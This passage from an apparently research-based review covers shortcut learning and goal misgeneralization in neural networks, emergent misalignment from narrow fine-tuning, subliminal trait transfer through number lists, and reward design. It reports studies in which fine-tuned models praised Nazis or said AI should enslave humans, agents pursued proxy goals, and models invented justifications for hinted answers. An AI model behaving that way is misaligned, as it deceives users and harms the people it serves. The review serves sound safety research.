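The theory describes linear or extremely wide networks. To test it on a more realistic network, Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on photographs in which 95% of water birds appeared in front of water and 95% of land birds in front of land. The rule the network learned matched the kernel's large-eigenvalue directions better than the true labels did. However, they identified that rule from the trained network's predictions, so the test does not show that the kernel can predict a shortcut in advance. Hermann and Lampinen's measurements of untrained networks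 are better evidence that it can.

### Gradient starvation

Classifiers usually train with logistic loss instead of squared error. Let the correct label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the network's score be $f=\sum_j w_jx_j$. The margin $m=yf$ is positive when the answer is right. The loss and the resulting change in each weight are

$$L=\ln(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \Delta w_i=\eta\,y\,x_i\,\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} .$$

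The last factor, the error term, is the same for every cue. It starts at ½ and falls to 0.01 when the margin reaches 4.6. Once an easily used cue has made the margin large, the other cues in the same examples receive almost no gradient. Pezeshki and colleagues call this gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

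Cues with scales 3 and 1 again contribute in the ratio 9 to 1. At a margin of 4.6, the strong cue contributes 4.14 and the weak one 0.46, and the network gives the right answer a probability of 99%. If the strong cue is missing, the probability drops to 61%. If the strong cue points to the wrong answer, the margin is 0.46 − 4.14 = −3.68, and the network gives that answer a probability of 98%.

Unlike squared error, logistic loss never quite reaches zero, so the weak cue's contribution never stops growing. Solving for the margin $m$ gives $m+e^m=1+10\,\eta t$ when the two cues train together, and $m+e^m=1+\eta t$ when the weak cue trains alone. The weak cue's contribution reaches 4.6 at $\eta t\approx 103$ when it trains alone, but only at $\eta t\approx 10^{19}$ when it trains with the strong cue, because the total margin must then reach 46. In practice, the strong cue overshadows the weak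 one, although the weak cue could in theory recover with enough training.

Starvation requires the same examples to contain both cues. If the cues appeared in separate examples, learning one would not reduce the error on examples containing the other. Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this effect for wide networks trained with a penalty on large weights. When two cues overlap in the examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

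In one experiment, networks sorted handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The experimenters deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. The digit's colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Accuracy fell from 91.1% in training to 23.7% in the test, while networks trained on grey images scored 73.0%. Because colour was the more reliable cue in training, even a learner with no bias would have relied on it.

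Their experiment with photographs of celebrities does not have this problem, because the network classified hair as blond or dark, and the hair was visible. Blond men made up 0.85% of about 162,000 training images. The network was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% for blond men.

Squared error can produce shortcuts, as gradient starvation does. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed penalizing large outputs to counter starvation. Lim and colleagues proved that when this penalty is very strong, a linear classifier learns the same boundary as it would with squared error, and this boundary can still favour the shortcut.

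### What depth changes

A one-layer linear network learns fastest at the start, when the error is largest. Rubruck and colleagues give exact solutions showing that a two-layer linear network learns along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then rapidly. Each layer's gradient includes the other layer's weight as a factor, so a path with small weights in both layers learns slowly until those weights have grown a little.

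This can greatly increase the advantage of the strong cue. Suppose each cue has its own path through two layers, so that its total weight is a product $w_i=u_iv_i$, with $u_i$ and $v_i$ equal at the start. For small steps and a prediction error $e$,

$$\Delta w_i\approx 2\,\eta\,w_i\,x_i\,e .$$

Growth is now proportional to the weight itself, as with compound interest. In the time it takes the weak cue's weight to grow by a factor of $g$, the strong cue's grows by a factor of $g^3$. If both weights start at 0.001, then after training on joint trials the strong cue contributes about 0.993 and the weak cue about 0.007, a ratio of 144 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Smaller starting weights make the ratio larger.

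This effect requires separate paths for the cues as well as extra layers. In a linear network that starts with very small weights, if the cues always occur together and share all their hidden units, the ratio stays close to 9 to 1 at any depth. The nonlinear units of ordinary networks can create separate paths by responding to some cues and not others.

### Experiments that set cues against each other

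Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, gave networks one simple cue and 49 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One threshold separated the two classes on the simple cue, but on each complex cue the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. After training, they shuffled a cue's values among the test examples so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the complex cues at once did not change it. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a fully connected network even with 249 complex cues.

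In an image version, each picture combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

Networks can also learn a simple cue when more accurate ones are available. Shah and colleagues used data in which a simple cue was right 95% of the time and complex cues, with seven bands each, were always right. The networks used only the simple cue and scored about 95%. When the researchers removed the simple cue, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and scored 100%. The bias therefore lowered their accuracy even on test data that resembled the training data.

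Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers had shown such extreme effects on partly artificial data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Hermann and Lampinen's data were artificial too, but the effect was less extreme. Each input was a string of 32 bits. One half contained an easy cue, which a linear rule could extract, and the other half contained a hard cue, which required comparing bits with each other. The hard cue was right 90% of the time. The network relied on the hard cue when the easy one was barely better than chance, but preferred the easy cue when it was right 80% of the time.

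Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguished a cue's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated examples from two numbers and made one more available by scaling it up. The less available number predicted the label 90% of the time. They measured bias, on a scale from −1 to 1, as how much more a network relied on the more available cue than the statistically best classifier did.

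When the two cues were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. They were clearly biased towards a cue with 64 times the scale of the other, even though it was right only 85% of the time. The bias increased with the number of layers, and linear networks, unlike nonlinear ones, had almost none.

The last result is consistent with the 9-to-1 split, which also came from a linear learner, because the data differed. Hermann and colleagues' cues were noisy and sometimes disagreed, so the examples determined how much weight each cue deserved, and a linear network could find the right balance whatever the cues' scales. In the two-cue example the cues never disagree, so the learner's bias determines how it weights them.

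Hermann and colleagues also proved, using several approximations, that a wide two-layer network with standard nonlinear units favours the more available of two equally predictive cues. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the proof is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. Networks that classified birds in photographs also relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Reducing the background's area or removing its colour improved their accuracy on birds shown in the wrong setting.

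None of these experiments found a result like the crossed one in Garcia's rats. The labels had no meaning for the network, and Hermann and Lampinen matched colours to shapes at random. The experiments therefore measure something closer to salience than to prepared learning.

### Agents that went right instead of to the coin

The same ambiguity can affect which goal an agent pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the video game CoinRun. The character starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in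 which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for in training.

The score alone can be misleading, because an agent heading right will often run into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent could have scored higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

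Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it, and larger shares helped more. The kernel account may explain why so few levels can be enough. In the two-cue example, suppose the strong cue occurs alone, with no outcome, on 2% of trials, and both cues occur together with the outcome on the rest. The direction that separates the cues then has an eigenvalue of about 0.018. With a learning rate of 0.05, the learner halves its distance from the correct weights about every 780 trials. If half the trials separated the cues, each halving would take about 57 trials. Learning from rare conflicts is therefore slow but possible, and game-playing agents train for millions of steps.

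But rare conflicts also give an agent little incentive to learn the intended goal. An agent that always ran right would lose at most 2% of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can lead to the wrong goal if the situations that separate the goals are rare enough. The theorem does not establish that this will happen at any particular share of such situations, and at 2% the CoinRun agents mostly avoided it.

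The variety does not have to cover every possible position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere in it. Agents needed more variety in a maze. Langosco and colleagues rewarded them for reaching a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear in a progressively larger region around the corner. The agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

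In the CoinRun agents, the critic (a learned value function) and the actor (which chose the moves) had learned different wrong goals. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. To test what goal the actor had learned, the experimenters let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through it all 114 times. Correcting the critic's values might therefore not correct the agent's behavior.

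An agent may not represent the intended goal. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a second network to decide when a CoinRun agent should ask an expert for help. When this network received the game image, it asked 11.4% of the time if the coin was present and never if it was absent. When it received only the agent's internal activity, it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This suggests the agent's internal activity contained no usable information about the coin. If so, a designer who paused training to search the agent's network for the concept of a coin would have found no such concept to attach reward to.

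### Shortcuts in language models

Later work has found similar problems in language models. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) lists several reported shortcuts, including word overlap between two sentences, negation, the position of an answer and writing style.

Models that write out their reasoning can still use shortcuts. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studied models trained on arithmetic problems with intermediate steps. In some problems, one of the numbers was 0, 2 or 19, which gave a direct clue to the answer. Throughout training, the models relied more on skipping steps in these problems than in the full test set. Although the problems were artificial, the result resembles an earlier finding that models follow a hint about what a famous professor thinks and then invent a justification for the answer.

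Safety training can teach shortcuts too. Models trained to resist attacks may judge a text by its position, its subject or certain trigger words instead of by the instructions it contains. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found worse effects in agents that carry out tasks over several steps. Some failed at the first step, before receiving any outside information that could have contained an attack.

A network is especially likely to learn a misleading cue when examples are scarce. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) considers tasks in which the few labelled examples fit both the intended rule and a misleading one, although a person could explain the difference in words. A large model's general ability does not remove this ambiguity, because both rules give the right answers in training.

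### Does simplicity favour the intended goal?

A preference for simple functions rules out many of the strange goals that would fit the same training as "collect the coin", because most of them are more complex. Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can be useful when the dominant cue also holds in new situations, because it keeps a network from fitting minor cues. But sometimes another goal that fits the training is just as simple as the intended one, and then a preference for simplicity won't reliably lead the network to the intended goal.

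Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. "Go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" are equally short rules, and both fit the training perfectly. The agents went to the yellow gem 89% of the time. Colour was also easier to read than shape from Hermann and Lampinen's untrained image networks, so measuring how easily each feature can be read from an untrained network might have predicted the agents' choice better than any comparison of the rules in English. In CoinRun, too, "go right" and "go to the coin" are about equally short, but an agent can go right without recognizing the coin.

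Besides simplicity, frequency may make a goal easier to learn. In another maze, agents needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that one reason is that agents come across keys more often than they earn rewards. They make the same point about evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care more about food and love than about their number of descendants.

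The claim that networks learn the simplest cue is weak without an account of which cues are simple for a particular network at the time of training. For a network with random weights, simplicity depends mainly on the architecture and the form of the data. A pretrained language model already has many broad concepts, so a general trait may be easier for it to learn than the narrow behaviour in the examples. This is one possible explanation of emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

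## How a narrow lesson spreads in a language model

A language model has already learned how helpful, sarcastic, old-fashioned and malicious people write before a developer fine-tunes it. A few thousand more examples can teach it little from scratch, but they can change how strongly it shows a trait it already represents. These existing concepts are probably the strongest inductive bias in fine-tuning. If every example contains bad code, the model could learn to write bad code or become a worse assistant in general, and both would fit the examples equally well.

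The learner with two cues of scales 3 and 1 illustrates the difference. Suppose the cue with scale 3 is a general one, present in every conversation, and the cue with scale 1 is a request for code. If every training example contains both, the general cue ends up with 0.9 of the strength and the request for code with 0.1. A question about boredom contains only the general cue, so 90% of the bad behaviour carries over to it. If the scales were reversed, only 10% would. On this account, pretraining matters because it sets the scales.

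### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered emergent misalignment by accident in 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that neither of them mentions. After being fine-tuned on these examples, GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised the Nazis, wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested antifreeze muffins to someone who was tired of their husband.

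GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so less often. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) cite rates of about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and got 6.6% when they repeated the Qwen experiment.

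The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the controls. Training on secure code with the same requests produced no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. The misalignment also disappeared when users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes, although the assistant's answers were identical. Training on only 500 different examples instead of 6,000 produced little misalignment. The team also compared their model with a jailbroken one, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often but gave more malicious answers to innocent questions, which a simple loss of safety training would not explain.

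Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control's examples does misbehave when a question contains cues from the training requests. They also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, its misalignment rate stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when the model was instructed to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. The two-cue learner behaves similarly. Helpful conversations present the general cue without the bad outcome, so the learner associates the bad behaviour with the code cue instead.

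### Why the broad solution might be easier

In 2026 Anna Soligo and colleagues compared models that had learned a narrow form of misalignment with models that had learned a general one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general solution was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. No run both fitted the advice as well as the others and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. Other schedules or methods might still find a narrower solution.

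Zhang and colleagues also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions, taken from a website where users vote on answers. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. A model can apparently become misaligned without any bad examples, so part of the effect may come from forgetting earlier safety training.

The fine-tuning method can also determine whether a narrow solution is available. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix a correction built from two much smaller matrices. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code and got misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA, but 0.3% of the time when they updated all the weights. They argue that a broad persona is an easy way to reduce the training error, and that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the flawed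 code without it. However, training on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers 22% to 24% of the time even with full fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to how far the training data are from the test questions in the model's internal representations.

Researchers disagree about what exactly spreads. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) identifies an internal feature that can steer GPT-4o towards misalignment. In pretraining text, this feature responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona". *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models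 nearly restored their normal behaviour. The web documents that best matched these features included many stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal activity. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Telling an ordinary model to be evil produced no such pattern. Writing the same training content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The internal directions associated with misalignment also differed between datasets. Removing the direction found in an insecure-code model made a model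 trained on bad medical advice more misaligned.

The kernel account suggests a pattern like this, because a training step most affects examples that the network processes similarly to the one it was trained on. Distance helps predict which questions the change will affect, but it does not explain why training on flawed code leads a model to praise Nazis rather than just give careless answers. A persona feature could explain the content of the answers and still be more active on some prompts than others. There is strong evidence against a single switch that makes a model evil on every prompt, but weaker evidence against personas in general. Why narrow data generalize so broadly is still an open question, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

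### Old bird names

A lesson learned from harmless data can spread in the same way. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. The model adopted a 19th-century persona even on subjects unrelated to birds. It could have learned only the list of old names, but it already had a concept of a writer from that period, and that concept fitted every example.

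The effect was much weaker in open models. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding ordinary data could strengthen it. They gave Qwen3-8B 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets an archaic name. On general questions that mentioned Michael, the model's answers sounded like the 19th century only 8.1% of the time. With another 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asks for a bird and gets a name still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other users.

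Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the original examples, Michael and the request for a bird always occur together, and the training favours linking the archaic style to the request. Adding examples with modern names means the request no longer predicts the style, so Michael becomes the better cue. A developer who tested the 600 examples separately would have greatly underestimated what a model could learn from them.

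### Subliminal learning

A trait can also spread through data with no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait. A "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, trains on the lists and comes to prefer owls. The preference transferred mainly when teacher and student had the same starting weights.

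Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the table of how much each weight affects each output on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

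$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0 .$$

If a teacher model acquired a trait through a small gradient step, training a student model to imitate its outputs cannot, to a first approximation, push the student away from that trait, whatever the inputs are about. The proof assumes that both models start from the same weights, that the teacher stays close to them and that the student takes a single small step. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, it does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change.

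Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over many training steps. They gave a small network ten outputs for recognizing digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. One copy of the network, the teacher, learned to recognize digits. Another copy, the student, started from the same weights and learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs, seeing only random noise. The student then recognized 55% of digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. On average, its updates overlapped only slightly with those that would have taught it digits (cosine 0.0075), but removing that overlap reduced its accuracy to chance without affecting how well it matched the extra outputs.

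A shared starting point helps a great deal but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used number lists to pass animal preferences between small Pythia language models. They compared each student model with control students whose lists came from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
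|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some of the signal may be simpler than the theorem suggests. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. Students from another model family, OLMo, acquired only 5% to 36%.

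Subliminal learning also seems to depend on concepts the student already has. Blank and colleagues found that instructing a model to love an animal has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the vector nor training on the numbers created a preference.

The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. The trained model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only about 13% when the test had no instruction. The effect vanished when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA. However, Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with full fine-tuning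 in a Pythia model, so the title is too broad.

### Predicting how far a trait spreads

Developers cannot use any of these experiments to estimate how far a trait will spread before testing for it. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a fairly regular pattern in how traits spread. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: two Qwen models, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba, which is not a transformer. In some runs they trained the model to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and in others to agree excessively with the user (sycophancy) about legal or medical questions. They then measured how often each model showed the trait in its training domain and in others, such as cooking, DIY and cybersecurity.

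A plot of one rate against the other is usually curved, because rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%. The probit transform straightens it. It converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for this transform, the relationship is

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}).$$

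The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly the outside rate rises with the inside rate, and $\alpha$ sets the level of the outside rate when the inside rate is 50%. For each pair of domains, all five models fell close to the same line when training updated every layer. For medical and DIY advice, the line accounted for 97% of the variation.

The line is less accurate when used for prediction. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it accounted for a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. For unsafe advice, 7 of the 50 predictions were worse than using the fifth model's average.

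Ordinary ways of restraining a network barely changed the slope. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, and replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA each changed it by at most 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B. These settings, along with the learning rate and the length of training, mostly moved models along the same line. They reduced the spread mainly because the models learned less of the trait. Drake and Eberstadt found a much larger effect of LoRA, but with insecure code, and their medical-advice results suggest that the type of data matters.

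Changing which layers could learn had more effect. Mukherjee and colleagues updated only three consecutive layers at a time. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a gentler slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models. For models trained on medical data and tested on DIY questions, the slope was 0.63 when the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when the last three were.

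A gentler slope does not always mean less spread, because the outside rate also depends on the intercept. If both lines had an intercept of −1, the gentler one would give less spread at an inside rate of 84%, which converts to 0.994. The early-layer line would give −1 + 0.63 × 0.994 = −0.37, or an outside rate of 35%, and the late-layer line would give −1 + 0.37 × 0.994 = −0.63, or 26%.

| Rate inside the domain | Outside, early layers | Outside, late layers |
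|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 84% | 35% | 26% |
| 98% | 62% | 41% |

When the inside rate is below 50%, the gentler slope gives the higher outside rate. The intercepts can also differ. If the late-layer intercept were −0.7 instead of −1, an inside rate of 84% would give 37% outside, slightly more than with the early layers.

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared the actual rates. They paired early-layer and late-layer runs of the same model whose inside rates differed by no more than two percentage points. The late-layer run had the lower outside rate in 63.2% of 1,450 comparisons, and the median difference was only 1.95 points. But many of these models had learned little of the trait. In the 376 comparisons where both runs had an inside rate of at least 50%, the late-layer run had the lower outside rate 94.4% of the time, and the median difference was 28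 points. Training only late layers seems useful mainly when a model learns the trait well.

The rates depend heavily on who or what judges the answers. On the same 547,156 answers about medicine and DIY, the main judge classified 25.4% as unsafe, but under the stricter criteria from Betley's original experiment, only 4.3% counted as misaligned. The slope for late layers was lower by either standard. So rates from different papers are hard to compare, even when the pattern within each paper is clear.

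The reason depth matters is also unclear. When the researchers added an "unsafe" vector to the model's activity instead of changing its weights, the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. Depth also did not matter for sycophancy. Training either the early or the late layers gave a line close to $p_{\text{out}}=p_{\text{in}}$, so a model that agreed too readily on legal questions did so about as often on financial ones.

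## Building signals of reward and harm into an artificial agent

A developer who fine-tunes a language model has to work with the concepts the model already has, but a designer who starts before any learning can choose which events will count as reward or harm. Evolution made that choice for animals, and some of the first computer experiments on building in these signals copied evolution.

### Searching for a reward function

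In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their artificial organisms inherited a way of judging situations as good or bad, and learned during their lives to reach the good ones. Learning and evolution together were better at producing populations that survived than either was alone. The inherited judgement was closer to a value function than to a reward function, because it rated situations directly.

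Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched for the reward function itself. They distinguish fitness, which scores an agent's whole life and which the agent never receives, from reward, the number it gets at each step and learns from. For each candidate reward function $r$, they simulated many lives $h$ in varying worlds and computed the average fitness $F$. The optimal reward function is

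$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}\,[F(h)\mid r].$$

In one experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Every step on which it was not hungry added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

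| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most, and in that row thirst lowers the reward by 0.04. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-only function penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so rewarding that the agent seldom ate.

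In a second experiment, food appeared inside closed boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes from the start, so the agent was already good at it when the food arrived. In both experiments, the inherited reward reflected what was the same in every world (water makes eating possible), and the agent learned what varied, such as where the water was. Dunlap and Stephens's flies showed a similar split between inheritance and learning when they inherited a readiness to learn about odour.

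An agent with unlimited time could have learned the value of water from food rewards alone. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested whether such extra rewards only compensate for an agent's limits. A simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and the designer's goal was for it to eat as many as possible. Reaching a worm could require planning eight steps ahead. The researchers added a bonus for any action the bird had not taken recently in the same place. The bonus helped birds that could plan an intermediate number of steps ahead, sometimes as much as planning two steps further would have. It did not help birds that could plan eight steps ahead.

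In another version, the bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it could not see the worm from a distance or remember where it had already looked.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.09 |
| Acts at random | 60 |
| Rewarded for eating and for neglected actions | 745 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 1,153 |

The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck because it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. The best reward function gave the bonus almost seven times the weight of eating, although the designer cared only about eating. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the goal. A bonus that suits a forgetful bird would probably make one with a better memory wander unnecessarily.

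These searches also need a correct fitness score. Counting worms is easy, but a designer who could reliably score an agent's whole life for honesty or kindness would already have solved much of the problem. The method in Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* adjusts the reward function during the agent's life instead of testing every candidate, but it still needs a score for the designer's goal.

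### Intrinsic fear

Some harms, such as car crashes, are easy to recognize once they have happened, but it is harder to make an agent keep avoiding them. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied deep Q-networks, which estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and learn from stored experience. Once such an agent avoids catastrophes, they become a tiny share of its training data, so the network forgets about them and the agent repeats them. A larger punishment doesn't help, because the agent forgets that too.

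Their solution is a second network, the fear model, which learns to recognize situations that come shortly before a catastrophe. After each catastrophe, the agent puts the last few situations into a permanent danger store and the earlier ones into a safe store. The number of situations that count as dangerous is the fear radius. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both stores and outputs a score $F(s)$ between 0 and 1. The agent subtracts this score, multiplied by a fear factor $\lambda$, from the target for its value estimate:

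$$y = r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s').$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward and $s'$ is the next situation. In Byrnes's theory of the salt-starved rats, a fixed signal similarly trains a predictor whose output then affects value.

Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear on a simple game in which a player earns more for standing higher on a hill but dies if it walks off the top. An ordinary deep Q-network soon learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it started walking right wherever it was. Agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Showing the ordinary network its past catastrophes more often did not produce the same improvement.

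The fear radius mattered in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. With a short radius, the fear model sometimes gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 worked better. In three Atari games, agents with a fear model scored higher than agents without one, but in Seaquest they died about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been trading lives for points.

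The penalty biases the agent against going near a catastrophe, even when going near one is the best choice. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal agent is in the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$. Lipton and colleagues prove that an agent that behaves optimally under the fear penalty earns an average reward at most $\lambda\epsilon$ below the best possible. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is 2%, the loss is at most 0.01. On the hill, $\lambda$ was 40, so once $\epsilon$ reaches 2.5% the bound is at least 1 and rules out no possible loss. Their example of a robot barber is awkward for the method, because giving the closest shave requires coming close to cutting the customer.

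Training a classifier on equal numbers of safe and dangerous situations also exaggerates the danger. Suppose 1% of all recorded situations came shortly before a catastrophe. A situation with that average risk makes up the same share of the safe situations as of the dangerous ones, so an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of each would give it a score of 50% instead of 1%.

A more basic limitation of intrinsic fear is that the designer specifies which outcome is bad, such as a crash, but not which cues predict it. The fear model links crashes to whatever distinguishes the last few situations before them. If every crash in training happened in the rain, the model could learn to treat rain as a sign of danger. A poisoned rat is predisposed to associate its illness with something it tasted, even hours later. The fear model has no comparable preference among cues, and it labels the real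 cause as safe if that cause came before the fear radius began.

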